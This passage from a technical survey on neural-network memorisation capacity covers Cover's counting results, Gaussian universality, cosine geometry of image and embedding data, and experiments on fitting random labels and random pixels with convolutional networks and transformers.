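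*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* extends the count to such data. If all the points together span r dimensions and any s of them are linearly independent, the number of separable labelings lies between Cover's counts for dimensions s and r. The paper also proves that when a data set is divided into pieces, such as subspaces or curved surfaces, the capacity of the whole set (in the earlier sense, with at least half the labelings separable) is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any piece spans.

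For vectors in dimension 10,000 with only ten nonzero coordinates each, the capacity is 20, because it must hold even when all the points use the same ten coordinates. The capacity is usually far higher for vectors whose nonzero positions are scattered at random.

A piece can span a space of much higher dimension than its own. The curve (t, t², …, t^d) is one-dimensional, but any stretch of it spans all d dimensions, so random points on it have the full capacity of 2d. Points on a straight line through the origin, which is also one-dimensional, have a capacity of 2.

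### Gaussian universality and its conditions

Gerace and colleagues also proved a theorem behind the match they found between the lowest training loss on images and on Gaussian points. It covers linear classifiers on mixtures of Gaussian clouds, with n and d growing in proportion, and has three conditions:

- The labels are coin flips, independent of the points.
- The loss is convex and treats the two labels symmetrically.
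- All the clouds have the same covariance matrix.

Under these conditions, the lowest loss does not depend on the positions of the clouds and is the same as for one cloud centred at the origin. If there is also no penalty on long weight vectors and the covariance has no zero eigenvalues, the covariance has no effect either, because the weights can compensate for it as before. The lowest loss is then the same as for standard Gaussian points.

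For the squared error, the clouds may even have different covariances, because the result needs only random labels and points that span all d dimensions. The outputs that a linear classifier can produce on n > d such points form a d-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional space of label lists. Wherever this subspace lies, a random list of labels has on average a fraction 1 − d/n of its squared length outside it.

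For other losses, the equal-covariance condition matters only slightly. Gerace and colleagues built a mixture of two clouds with very different covariances and found small deviations from the Gaussian curve. They suggest that real images match the curve so closely because the covariances of the different groups look similar after a fixed feature map. In raw images, some pixels are always zero, so the points don't span the whole space. The feature map also removes this problem.

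Universality concerns the lowest loss any weights can reach. Without a penalty on their length, the weights can be arbitrarily long, so the result gives no information about the margin or the number of training steps. Gerace and colleagues conjecture that universality extends to non-convex losses and leave networks with several trained layers to future work.

### Cosines in images and embeddings

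Real data vectors are usually far from orthogonal before centring. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026) embedded invoice texts in three input formats and found average cosines of 0.28 to 0.50 with SBERT, a model trained to embed sentences, and 0.93 to 0.97 with the language model DeBERTa. *The False Resonance* (2026) found cosines between 0.92 and 0.98 for random pairs of speech recordings embedded by emotion2vec, in all six of its data sets.

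A shared mean explains most of this. *The False Resonance* subtracts the mean before comparing recordings, because it would otherwise dominate the comparison. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures the effect in two language models by averaging each token's internal vectors over many contexts and comparing these averages with their common mean. In GPT-2, the distance from a token's average to the common mean is typically 0.8 times the mean's length in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last. By the formula above, the typical cosines between two tokens' averages are about 0.61 and 0.92. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, which gives cosines of about 0.7.

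The mean also distorts the effective dimension. Without centring, the formula for d₂ gives about 1.1 if most cosines are near 0.95, however widely the points spread around their mean. For this reason, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), a study of how varied language model outputs are, computes the participation ratio on centred embeddings. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports average cosines alongside IsoScore, which measures how evenly the variance fills the space and doesn't change when every point shifts by the same vector.

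Images have the same problem, plus one that centring can't fix. In CIFAR-10, pixel values between 0 and 1 average about 0.47, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two raw images have a typical cosine of about 0.78. Subtracting the mean image brings the average cosine to zero, but individual cosines remain large. The leading eigenvector, roughly overall brightness, carries about 29 percent of the variance, so d₂ is at most 1/0.29², or about 12. The typical cosine is then around 0.3, compared with 0.018 for random images in the same 3,072 dimensions.

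Other image data are similarly uneven. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) describes 1,000 centred images of handwritten digits as highly ill-conditioned, meaning their largest eigenvalues are far greater than their smallest. Whitening removes the unevenness by rescaling the eigenvector axes until all the variances are equal, which makes d₂ equal to d. But the points may still lie near a low-dimensional curved set. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) estimated the dimension of small image patches from the distances between nearest neighbours. Even after whitening, the estimate was only about 10 percent of the full dimension.

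### Memorizing random labels and random pixels

If near-orthogonality makes points easy to fit, a network should fit random images more easily than real ones. An early experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, supports this. Several standard networks reached 100 percent training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with random labels, and a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons reached 99.3 percent.

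They also shuffled the pixels of each image separately, or replaced them with Gaussian noise. Their Inception network, a convolutional network with 1.65 million parameters, still fitted every training example, and its loss began to fall sooner than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random images may be easier to fit because they are further apart than real images of the same category.

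These networks were large enough to fit the labels easily. A label from ten classes carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. That is a tenth of a bit per parameter of the Inception network. The experiment therefore doesn't show which inputs need the smallest network.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks with three convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer on three versions of CIFAR-10: real images with true labels, real images with random labels, and random pixels. For each version, they tried eight network widths, from 1/16 to 8 times the base width, and five training sets of 3,125 to 50,000 images.

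They did all of this under two training policies. One kept the batch size (the number of images per update) and the learning rate constant, and the other raised both in proportion to the number of images. This made 240 runs, each stopping at 100 percent training accuracy or after 100 epochs (passes through the data).

The width needed to fit n images grew roughly like a power of n. The table gives the exponents.

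| Training data | Constant batch size and learning rate | Both raised with n |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, true labels | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Real images, random labels | 0.4 | 0.35 to 0.48 |
| Random pixels | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.54 to 0.93 |

The number of weights in these networks grows roughly with the square of the width, so an exponent of 0.5 means that the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of images, as it would if each weight could store a fixed number of labels. Random pixels have exponents at or above 0.5, while random labels on real images have exponents below it. Random pixels also needed the widest networks, although they are by far the most nearly orthogonal of the three kinds of input.

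But when the network was wide enough, random pixels were again slightly faster to fit than random labels. At four times the base width and with a constant batch size, the number of epochs needed to reach 95 percent accuracy was close to a + b/n. The constant a was 10 for true labels, 35 for random labels and 29 for random pixels, while b was about 75,000 in all three cases. With 108 images per batch, the b/n term amounts to a start-up phase of about 700 updates.

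### Why random pixels might need wider networks

The architecture is one possible explanation. The theorems in the previous sections are about neurons that receive the whole input, but a convolutional neuron receives only a small patch and applies the same weights at every position. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 numbers, so two random patches have a typical cosine of 0.19, compared with 0.018 for whole inputs. Unlike random patches, real patches also share edges and smooth areas that a few filters can describe.

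Attri and Guth don't test this explanation, since they use only one family of networks. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) reports that convolutional networks fit more randomly labelled real images per parameter than fully connected ones. Because the labels were random, this is consistent with the idea that the advantage comes from the structure of the images.

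Training settings are another explanation, which Attri and Guth partly test by comparing their two policies. Raising the batch size and learning rate with n made random pixels harder to memorize. Under this policy, networks at four times the base width failed to memorize 12,500 or more random images within 100 epochs, but memorized every set of randomly labelled real images. Some runs on random pixels were unstable, and with one run per setting, chance may account for part of the irregularity.

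They didn't test longer training, which could matter a great deal. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured how long small two-layer transformers take to memorize random labels for short sequences of tokens. They first estimated each network's capacity in bits, then calculated the fraction f of that capacity that the labels would fill. The number of epochs needed was about

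12 · exp(11f)

for f between 0.02 and 0.51. Filling a tenth of the capacity took about 37 epochs and filling half took about 3,100. If convolutional networks followed the same formula, a limit of 100 epochs would stop them at about a fifth of their capacity. The exponents in the table would then partly measure training speed.

A third possibility is that networks can represent solutions that training doesn't find. For 50,000 Gaussian points in dimension 3,072 with two labels, Baum's construction needs only about 17 threshold neurons, but nothing directs gradient descent toward the extremely thin slabs it uses. Attri and Guth can't distinguish what a network can represent from what training finds, because they observe only trained networks.

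Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues tried to measure how many examples a network can fit through training. They trained each network on larger and larger sets until it could no longer fit them, and checked that training had ended at a minimum of the loss. With standard training methods, networks fitted far fewer examples than they had parameters. They fitted more with stochastic gradient descent than with gradient descent on the full data set.

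Song and Ye's trained transformers show a similar result, measured in bits. Their capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter, less than half of Cover's capacity of 2 bits per weight for a linear classifier. The comparison is loose because the transformers received sequences of tokens, not Gaussian vectors, and had to learn their own embeddings.
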